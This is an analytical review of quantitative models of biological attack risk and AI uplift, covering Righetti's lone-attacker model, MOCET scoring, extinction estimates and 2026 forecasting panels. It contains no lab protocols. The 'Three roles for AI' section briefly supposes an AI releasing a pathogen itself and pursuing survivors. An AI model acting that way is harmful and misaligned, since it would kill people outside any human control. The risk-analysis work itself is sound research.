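Anterola and colleagues tried to use SaferAI's method to set a common danger threshold for AI companies. For cyberattacks, they could start from crime statistics and realistic tests. For biology, they built a chain of six stages but did not estimate the frequency or harm of attacks, because there is no record of sophisticated modern attacks to base estimates on. The stage probabilities are also missing, and they describe these as expert opinions that nobody can validate against real attacks.

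They describe a possible threshold, which an AI model might cross if the simulation's 90th percentile showed attackers becoming, for example, twice as likely to complete the whole chain, with the improvement concentrated at the stages that now stop most people. No existing test is suitable for measuring this. The closest are Anthropic's trials of expert assistance, in which measured uplift rose from 1.82 to 1.97 times between two models and then seemed to fall with the next. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these changes may be noise.

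Anterola and colleagues argue that better planning advice may hardly change the chance of success while the laboratory stages remain difficult. This is true in absolute terms, because an attack that includes a step with a 1% chance of success can never succeed more than 1% of the time. But the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, so doubling any one of them doubles the total, however small the others are. Better planning therefore leaves the relative risk almost unchanged only if attackers' plans were already almost certain to be good enough.

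### Scoring an LLM's instructions

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, automate the whole calculation. They treat each step in a set of LLM-written instructions as something that either succeeds or fails. To estimate a step's chance of success, they find the 20 most similar items in a collection with known results and use the share that were correct. They multiply these probabilities together, then multiply by the average casualties in past attacks with the same weapon to get a score per attempt. Multiplying that by an assumed number of attempts per year gives a score per year.

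Kim and Potluri scored a small open LLM's instructions for one biological weapon at 0.58 casualties per attempt. They multiplied an automated estimate of the chance of success, 1.18%, by the average number of casualties in past events, 49.6. Assuming 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, they got 17.5 casualties a year. Two annotators with doctoral-level training estimated the chance of success at 16.5%, which would raise the annual figure to about 245. For a chemical weapon, the automated estimate was 0.82% and the human estimate was 0.5%.

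The assumed number of attempts is hard to defend because it implies more biological attacks in one country in one year than the 28 that Binder counted worldwide over 35 years. Also, the step probabilities measure whether the advice is correct, not whether a person could carry it out.

Kim and Potluri write that an error of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%. Their derivation covers errors that vary around a correct average, so that overestimates for some steps offset underestimates for others. If all the step probabilities in a 20-step protocol were 10% too high, the score would be almost seven times too high. They advise treating the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates and suggest that the scores are more reliable for comparing safety measures.

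### What decomposition gains and loses

Decomposition is useful mainly because it lets people see where they disagree. If two forecasters give annual risks of 0.01% and 1%, the totals alone don't explain why. A model might show that they agree about the laboratory work but that one expects 100 times as many attempts. They can then look for evidence about the number of attempts. A model also shows which uncertain input affects the total most, which is where better evidence would be most useful.

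A model includes only the attacks its builders thought of. SaferAI accepts that its choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible. Workshop participants suggested that many current models therefore give lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a government choose between defences, but it can't show that an AI system is safe.

More detail doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. SaferAI notes that an expert who estimates a whole stage can draw on experience of how such things usually turn out, but that experts who estimate its parts may each imagine a different attack. The number of steps can also change the answer. If a modeller splits a step with a 30% chance of success into three parts and gives each a seemingly generous 50%, the overall chance falls to 12.5%, even though the modeller has learned nothing new about the attack.

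Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. Two models that disagree about the total harm might still agree on which defence would prevent the most harm, which may be enough to make a decision.

Experiments can test parts of a model of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, even though nobody can test the whole model. For example, Active Site's laboratory trial showed that a model using the median forecast of 27% for novices with LLMs would have overstated their success at that part of the attack about fivefold.

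## A worked model of lone attackers and engineered epidemics

Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, estimates how often people attempt biological attacks and how much harm the attacks would do, two quantities that Anterola and colleagues left out. His model covers people who engineer a virus and release it on purpose, alone or in groups of up to five. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people who might do this, their chance of making the virus in a laboratory, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles outside the laboratory, how often they try, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

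He estimates the first four quantities separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (science graduates), and others. The table gives his central values, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
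| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same |

### People and skills

The number of people has the best evidence. For biology PhDs, Righetti starts with about 2,600 relevant US doctorates a year. He multiplies this by 16 for the years of graduates counted, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the work, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gives about 87,000. He raises this to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. The weakest assumption is the share who could afford the work, which he thinks could be anywhere from 20% to 85%. One reviewer asked whether an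 attacker could borrow the money.

Laboratory success means making a virus about as complex as influenza, given all the necessary equipment and no interference from the police. Some experts told Righetti that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance of success and novices 0–5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey implied a chance of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates.

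Righetti also tried error rates from other kinds of work. If the process has 14 difficult steps and people fail at each one 3% of the time, a rate he takes from surgery, they succeed at all of them 65% of the time (0.97^14). If they fail at each step 16% of the time, a standard figure for complex technical tasks, they succeed only 9% of the time. These results are too far apart to narrow the range much.

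Success also depends on how long people keep trying. The median survey respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. But Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year.

Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding arrest. Righetti compares it with other crimes that need planning. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target (6%), whereas 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). He uses judgment to choose a rate between the two. The choice is harder because the rate should apply only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, who are probably more capable than average. One reviewer objected that a good scientist "may be terrible at operational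 security issues".

### How many would try

An attempt means spending at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus and start an epidemic. Righetti estimates how often this happens from very few cases. The Maryland database has 13 cases since 1993 of individuals seeking biological agents other than toxins, and about half of those whose education is known were graduates. Six or seven cases among 21 million science graduates over 30 years come to 0.01 per million graduates a year.

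For another estimate, a researcher looked for past attackers who might have tried to start an epidemic if the biology had been easier. She found one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The model excludes all three organisations, so they are poor evidence of how often lone attackers would try.

The comparison with presidential assassination plots seems to contain an arithmetic error. The main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. But 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years is about 14 billion person-years, so the rate is closer to 0.002 per million. Righetti's appendix gives the lower figure, then estimates that one person in a billion makes a serious attempt each year, or 0.001 per million, with an upper limit of 0.02. The main model's rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million,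 is 30 times the appendix's estimate and above its upper limit.

An attempt rate higher than the one in the public record is defensible, because the record probably misses many plots. But if the main model's rates apply to everyone in each group, they imply 0.6 attempts a year by science graduates, 2 by others and 0.045 by biology PhDs. That is nearly 80 attempts in 30 years, about six times the 13 cases in the database. The database could also include cases that didn't involve a virus or any intent to start an epidemic.

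Righetti assumes that biology PhDs attempt attacks at ten times the rate of science graduates. He argues that the PhDs are more aware of the possibility and more likely to try because they are more likely to succeed. He also mentions the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 letter attacks. Four reviewers thought technically trained people might be less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

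### From a release to an epidemic

Righetti assumes a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic of more than 10,000 deaths, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose it, and an 80% chance that the outbreak would then take off. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withholds most of his reasons because they might help an attacker. His interval of 10–40% looks too narrow. Survey respondents were split over whether a suitable virus is known at all, and anyone confident that none is known should give a figure close to zero.

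He bases the number of deaths on natural epidemics. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a global record of epidemics covering four centuries. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. The number of epidemics varied widely over time, but the relative frequency of small and large ones was stable.

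The probability of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity increases, so extreme epidemics are relatively likely. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs once every 400 years on average, and that new diseases spreading from animals could make extreme epidemics up to three times as likely in the coming decades. In a conference abstract, they extrapolated this relationship far beyond any event in the data, to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and got an average interval of less than 12,000 years.

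Old records may also be a poor guide to the present. In *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), Glennerster, Snyder and Tan point out that researchers need a long record because pandemics are rare, but that advances such as antibiotics change how often they happen. According to Righetti, the same economists used only modern data in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2023) and removed epidemics with more than a billion deaths, which lowered the average from 2.2 million deaths a year during an epidemic to 1.5 million. He assumes an epidemic lasts two years, so the averages are about 4.4 million and 3 million deaths per epidemic.

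These averages depend heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the estimates Righetti compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill over 100 million. His own range is 100,000 to 10 million. He describes the lower end as Ebola, although the 2013–2016 outbreak killed only about 11,300 people. His model therefore gives very little weight to epidemics that kill between 10,000 and 100,000.

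The weakest assumption is that an engineered virus would be about as deadly as a natural one. An attacker might look for a deadlier virus or settle for whatever was easiest to make. Forecasters in the 2025 survey thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than the natural record implies.

### The baseline by hand

For biology PhDs, the calculation is

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million ≈ 0.006 completed attempts a year.

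The table does the same for all three groups.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make and release a virus | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Completed attempts a year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Share of the risk | 74% | 19% | 6% |

The total is about 0.0081 completed attempts a year, or about one every 120 years. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives an annual risk of 0.16%. Righetti reports 0.15%, with an interval of 0.02–1.4%, from a Monte Carlo simulation.

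Most of that interval can come from one input, the attempt rate for biology PhDs. If nothing else changes, the annual risk is 0.05% with that rate at the bottom of its range and 1.25% with it at the top. The baseline therefore depends mainly on how often someone in a group of 150,000 people wants to start an epidemic, and there is almost no evidence about that.

### Adding help from AI

In the main AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. AI also helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Righetti assumes no new safeguards, so the result is an estimate of what safeguards might prevent rather than a forecast.

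Raising the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% is only one of the changes he makes. The table adds them one at a time, using the hand calculation.

| Change | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
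| Science graduates and others try twice as often | 1.14% |

Righetti reports 1.05%, with an interval of 0.15–12.75%. Science graduates now account for 60% of the risk, biology PhDs for 21% and others for 18%. This fits the argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Its example is the average American mass shooter, who has no particular expertise.

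The table doesn't show the effect of better attack plans because Righetti leaves operational success unchanged. He assumes that AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the people who get through the laboratory stage because of AI.

Only about a third of the added risk comes directly from the graduates' improvement in the laboratory. Nearly half comes from the assumption that people would try twice as often if they knew AI could help them. That assumption is plausible, but no data support the factor of two, and three reviewers had doubts about raising the attempt rate at all.

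The original attempt rates matter even more. If science graduates and others start from the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million, with all other assumptions unchanged, the baseline risk falls only slightly, to 0.12%, but the risk with AI falls to 0.28%. AI then roughly doubles the risk instead of raising it sevenfold, because there are few unskilled would-be attackers for it to help.

In his summary tables, Righetti mislabels the operational rates as the share of people who "would still be caught", but his text and arithmetic treat them as success rates. Anyone who repeated the calculation using that label would get a baseline of 0.18%, which is close enough to seem right, but a risk of 2.7% with AI. The rate for science graduates also varies, from 26% in the detailed tables to 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% for both less-trained groups would raise the risk with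 AI to 2.0%.

### Expected deaths

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year in the baseline (146–35,000) and 14,000 with AI (1,200–305,000). Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 rather than 2,000 because his headline figures are medians of the simulated results, while 2.5 million is close to the average of a skewed distribution whose median is about 1 million.

Expected deaths should be an average rather than a median. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal (skewed, with a long upper tail), Righetti's medians and intervals imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. The average annual probabilities would also be higher than the medians, at roughly 0.35% and 2.6%. Quoting 14,000 as the expected toll with AI would therefore understate the average by about a factor of four.

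### Comparing the laboratory gain with trial evidence

No published trial has found anything close to a 10-point gain. In Active Site's trial, LLMs did not raise the share of people who finished the core tasks, though they raised success at a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4. If all three groups' laboratory success rose by that factor, the annual risk would rise from 0.16% to only 0.23%. Help could compound over several tasks, and later models may give better advice, so the 10-point scenario may describe a future system, though not the ones in the trial.

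Even if a trial found a 10-point gain, adding all 10 points to the model would probably overstate the risk. The trial Righetti specifies lasts three months and pays people to succeed, whereas he expects only 32% of real attackers to keep going that long. If only those people benefited, the graduates' success rate would rise by about 3 points, and the total risk with AI would be 0.71% instead of 1.14%. The true figure could be higher, because AI might help some people succeed sooner and help persistent attackers by more than 10 points.

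The specified trial would also be too small to detect the gain reliably. With 50 of its 100 participants in each group, we would expect about one success at most without AI and five or six with it. Zero successes against five would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.056). An AI company could therefore cross the threshold even though its trial result looked inconclusive.

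### Which changes matter most

Righetti also varied the inputs for science graduates while leaving everything else at the baseline. The median expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when the graduates' laboratory success was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when their attempt rate was raised to 1 per million. With both changes, the median rose above 100,000.

In the hand calculation, the higher success rate alone gives an annual risk of 0.44%, and the higher attempt rate alone gives 1.2%. Together they give over 10%, because ten times as many capable people are each trying 33 times as often. An AI system that made attacks easier would therefore be much more dangerous if publicity about it also made capable people more likely to attempt one. For the same reason, measures to discourage attempts would reduce the risk more if AI had already spread the skills.

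### If AI also helps discover viruses

In a more severe scenario, AI or another technology also helps experts design a virus that most of a government-appointed panel considers likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti raises the chance that a release starts an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the central death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million, with an upper limit of 100 million. He reports an annual risk of 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) and 52,000 expected deaths (4,000–985,000). The hand calculation gives a higher risk of 1.7%, probably because his new interval for the chance of an epidemic, 10–60%, has a median below 30%.

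The probability is about a quarter higher than in the main AI scenario, but expected deaths are nearly four times as high. Most of the extra harm comes from the assumption that a designed virus would be deadlier, which has no historical evidence behind it. One reviewer didn't change their forecast because they thought an existing pathogen was already that dangerous. Another pointed out that scientists could develop a vaccine faster if they knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start.

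The AI-produced viruses that Guerra cites make part of this scenario more credible, because Righetti's 2025 report treats such work as a possible future development. But a new virus that works in a laboratory does not meet his threshold unless it also has a good chance of spreading among people. Predicting spread from a design is much harder than showing that the virus works.

The scenario also assumes that the design reaches every lone attacker. If only biology PhDs could get or use it, and the chance of an epidemic stayed at 20% for everyone else, the hand calculation would give 1.26% instead of 1.7%. Experts' progress in virus design therefore adds most to this kind of risk if the results become public or if widely available AI systems can reproduce them.

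### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. Each reviewer estimated every input, saw the model's resulting estimate, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from it.

| | Righetti | Median reviewer |
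|---|---|---|
| Annual risk, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual risk with AI | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own. He acknowledges this may have anchored them. The medians also hide large differences between reviewers, some of whose ranges for the same input didn't overlap.

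Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The experts' median estimates were that AI would triple the annual risk, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but raise expected deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000. This may be because the medians come from different people, but one reviewer admitted losing track of their own views while working through the model.

### Groups, states and accidents

Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. This is a sensible way to study AI's effect, but it leaves out attackers who may account for much of the total risk. The panel of 12 experts he cites gave somewhat capable groups a 40–50% chance of success. If one such group tried every 50 years, with a 45% chance of success and Righetti's 20% chance of an epidemic, it would add 0.18% a year, more than doubling his baseline. The 50-year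 frequency is invented for illustration.

The model also omits states and accidents. Righetti suggests that omitting accidents may partly explain why his baseline is half the 0.3% in the 2025 survey.

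## Probabilities of human extinction from engineered pandemics, and AI's share

Righetti's most severe scenario has an upper limit of 100 million deaths, a little over 1% of humanity. Extinction would kill about 80 times as many people, and published estimates of its probability over a century range from under 0.0002% to 3.3%.

The best-known figures come from three works. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a poll of conference participants. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) compared three methods of estimating the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the highest figure in *The Precipice* (2020). Hadshar compares Ord's figure with the 2022 tournament's forecasts in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

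| Estimate | Method | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Informal poll | Extinction | By 2100 | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Risk from laboratory research | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extrapolation from terrorism | Extinction | 100 years | 0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extrapolation from war | Extinction | 100 years | 0.005% |
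| Ord | Personal judgment | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 3.3% (1 in 30) |

The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.01% from superforecasters and 1% from biorisk experts, fall inside this range.

### The 2008 poll

Participants in a July 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows three of the medians that Sandberg and Bostrom reported.

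| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but only a fortieth as likely to kill everyone. They didn't show how they arrived at these estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried about them than most scientists are.

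### Calculating the risk from research, terrorism and war

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took the poll's 2% as their first estimate. They considered such answers subjective and unreliable, so they calculated others from data.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the existential risk from research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They started with an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the annual chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, which gives an annual risk between 1 in 60 million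 and 1 in 1.25 million. They call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". Assuming 1 in 100 instead would make the estimated risk 100 times as high, and there are no data to show which assumption is more accurate.

Their other calculation extends the pattern of past attacks. Earlier research suggested that the chance of a biological or chemical attack killing more than *x* people is roughly *x*^−0.5, so an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this large would lead to extinction:

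1 × (5 × 10⁹)^−0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about 1 in 700,000.

For war the exponent is 0.41. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for a death toll this large, and again a 10% chance of extinction:

0.5 × (5 × 10⁹)^−0.41 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or about 1 in 2 million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie label this method "naive", and the terrorism version fits the record of small attacks poorly. The formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but the figure of one attack a year comes from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. The formula also implies that a tenth of attacks kill at least 100 people, in which case the chance that none of the 42 would do so is about 1%. Counting only deadly attacks would reduce the estimate about fortyfold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie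 also cite Aum Shinrikyo's attacks as an example of an event with more than 1,000 casualties, but the total is that high only if it includes the injured. A curve that includes injuries can't be used to estimate how often attacks kill billions.

The estimate depends even more on the exponent. Clauset and Woodard's curve covers terrorism with all weapons. At about 25 attacks a year that kill ten or more people, it gives an annual chance of about 1 in 60 billion that an attack kills 5 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's curve gives 1 in 70,000, more than 800,000 times as high. The two curves describe different weapons, but neither is very reliable at that size, because 5 billion deaths is over a million times the toll of the deadliest terrorist attack on record.

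These objections mostly suggest that the terrorism figure is too high, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider their calculations conservative because historical data don't reflect how much easier it may become to build advanced weapons. They add that accounting for uncertainty usually raises the estimate of a very small risk. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the terrorism figure of 1.4 in a million a year is right, but allows a 1% chance that the true risk is the poll's 2% a century, or about 200 in a million a year. Their overall estimate should be 3.4 in a million a year, more than double the terrorism figure. The argument is sound, but most of the resulting estimate comes from the poll, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted an alternative to.

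### From mass death to extinction

The estimates also make very different assumptions about how often an enormous pandemic would kill everyone.

| Estimate | Starting point | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 poll, natural pandemic | 1 billion dead | 1 in 100 |
| 2008 poll, engineered pandemic | 1 billion dead | 1 in 5 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research | Any global pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
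| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism and war | 5 billion dead | 1 in 10 |

The poll's figures here are approximate because each is one median divided by another. The same calculation on the 2022 superforecasters' answers gives a 1 in 80 chance of extinction once a tenth of humanity has died, and on the biorisk experts' answers it gives 1 in 3.

A disease that killed everyone would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance, and defeat detection and treatment. Distance did not stop the 1918 influenza from reaching almost every human community, but the disease killed only a small share of the people it reached. The worst losses that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite came after Europeans arrived in the Americas, among Native American peoples who had neither immunity nor modern medicine. The Western Abenaki, for example, lost 98% of their population. The same loss worldwide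 today would leave about 160 million people alive.

Some of those collapses followed the arrival of several diseases at once, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the worst attacks could also involve more than one disease. Even three epidemics in a row that each killed 98% of the remaining population would leave 64,000 survivors, well above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. This assumes that each epidemic strikes the survivors at random. An island that escaped the first epidemic might escape the others too, which would leave more survivors. But people whose hospitals and food supplies had already failed would be more likely to die in the next epidemic.

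Evolution offers some protection against natural diseases, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly often has less chance to spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept this but argue that biotechnology might get around the trade-off. No known disease combines the worst levels of spread, lethality and resistance to treatment. Each occurs in some disease, but that doesn't mean one pathogen could have all three. A released pathogen would also keep evolving, and milder variants might come to dominate, though perhaps too late to help most people.

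Disease has driven other species to extinction, mostly amphibians but also a rat found only on Christmas Island. The rat is a poor comparison for people, who live on every continent and can deliberately isolate themselves.

If the disease left survivors, extinction would require them to die out afterwards. In 2017, 5 billion deaths would have left about 2.5 billion people. In their terrorism and war calculations, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a 10% chance that social breakdown or other knock-on effects would kill the survivors, but they don't derive this figure. Ord's event is broader because it includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Someone who thinks that a few million survivors would live on but never rebuild should give Ord's event a much higher probability than extinction.

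Forecasters who estimate this step directly may start from the same guesses. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Besiroglu (2019) asked Metaculus users whether a global biological catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. The question's introduction quotes both the 2008 poll and the terrorism calculation, so an answer close to either would only weakly confirm it.

### Thorstad's criticism of Ord

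Ord published no calculation behind his 1 in 30 estimate. He presents his numbers as judgments that could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put this one between about 1% and 10%. In an interview quoted in Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), Ord argues that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who can use it may become thousands or millions of times larger, making it more likely to include one of the very few people who want to kill everyone.

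Thorstad argues that Ord provides far too little evidence for such extraordinary claims. Wider access to biotechnology and weak regulation are reasons to think the risk is growing, but they don't show that it is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 30,000. This criticism seems only partly right to me, because the size of the growth matters. The terrorism calculation's 0.014% a century would have to rise about 240-fold to reach 3.3%, and Ord expects the pool to grow by more than that.

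But most of the newcomers could carry out only small attacks, so the risk of extinction need not grow in proportion to the size of the pool.

Thorstad also disputes Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He doubts that anyone believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. Readers replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. This reply refutes Thorstad's example but isn't evidence for Ord's number.

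Thorstad also argues that experts widely consider the risk this century to be quite low. One reader objected that his evidence for this consensus was thin, consisting of some health researchers at King's College, a panel that one of them convened, and one other research team. The tournament's biorisk experts are a counterexample. Their median estimate was 1%, which is closer to Ord's figure than to the superforecasters', though only seven of them answered.

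The best evidence may be too dangerous to publish, as defenders of high estimates can also argue, but that gives outsiders no reason to prefer 1 in 30 to 1 in 3,000. The difference matters even to people who would want precautions either way. *Critical Review of The Precipice* points out that a much lower number would undermine Ord's central thesis that humanity is living through a short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk.

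### Three roles for AI

AI could contribute to a catastrophic pandemic by coaching a human attacker, by speeding up biological research in general, or by releasing a pathogen on its own. Faster research would also bring better vaccines, so it could lower the risk overall. The shares of responsibility assigned to these routes need not add up to 100%. If an attacker needed both a chatbot's coaching and a discovery that AI had brought forward by ten years, removing either would have prevented the attack, so each could be counted as fully responsible.

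Most older estimates don't separate these roles. In the 2008 poll, a pandemic released by a superintelligent AI would fit under both "engineered pandemic" and "superintelligent AI", while one released by a person with AI's help would fit only under the first. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculations use historical data and so leave out all three roles. Ord estimates the risk from unaligned AI separately, at 10%, so his 3.3% for engineered pandemics presumably covers human attackers, with or without help from AI.

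The overlap could change the tournament's results considerably. According to Hadshar, forecasters listed bioweapons among the ways an AI might cause human extinction. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. If one in 38 of those AI extinctions involved an engineered pathogen, they would account for the entire 0.01%. An AI might also be more dangerous than a human attacker after the first outbreak, because it could go on pursuing the survivors. Some forecasters doubted it would, since killing millions of people in remote places would take a lot of resources and gain it little.

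Forecasters have trouble deciding which deaths to count as due to AI. In a set of forecasts from the group Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster gives a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The same forecaster puts the chance of a million deaths due to AI at 70% if that happens and 20% if it doesn't, or 40% overall. These figures include misuse and AI-powered wars, and the forecaster notes that they overlap with the separate forecast for war. Adding the two forecasts would therefore count some deaths twice.

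### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050. The table compares the panel's forecasts with those of the institute's LLM ensemble, which answered similar questions in September.

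| | AI-caused, by 2030 | AI-caused, by 2050 | AI-caused, by 2100 | Any cause, by 2050 | Any cause, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 4.2% | 10% |
| LLM ensemble | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 19% |

Subtracting the AI-caused forecasts from the totals for 2050 leaves 2.2% for the experts and 2.5% for the LLMs. The two groups therefore roughly agree about other catastrophes, and nearly all of their disagreement is about AI. (Differences between medians are only a rough guide to what individual forecasters think.)

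The experts' forecasts depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher if progress is rapid, which matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. But for 2030, the median is more than twelve times higher, at 1% with rapid progress compared with 0.08% with slow progress.

The institute also calculated what share of all catastrophic risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as independent of AI. If the makers of an engineered pandemic had used AI in their research, an expert in the first group might count it as an AI catastrophe, while one in the second would count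 it as biological. Their shares could therefore differ widely even if they agreed on how likely the pandemic was.

### The LLM ensemble

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard of the ensemble's forecasts. Each week, four LLMs search the web and submit probabilities with a short rationale and their main sources, and the institute publishes the median. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

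The four models' forecasts of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because the middle two forecasts must average 6%, both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore gave similar forecasts, while Claude Opus 5's was much lower.

The models also forecast the risk if AI improved faster than predicted. When each model assumed a capability score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for March 2027, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

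The dashboard has separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics, with thresholds for illness and economic damage as well as deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these epidemics among "AI-related incidents", although people can start an epidemic without AI. The proximate-cause test in the forecasts of AI-caused catastrophes could exclude a pandemic that a person started with a chatbot's help. Neither set of forecasts isolates the epidemics that would not have happened without AI.

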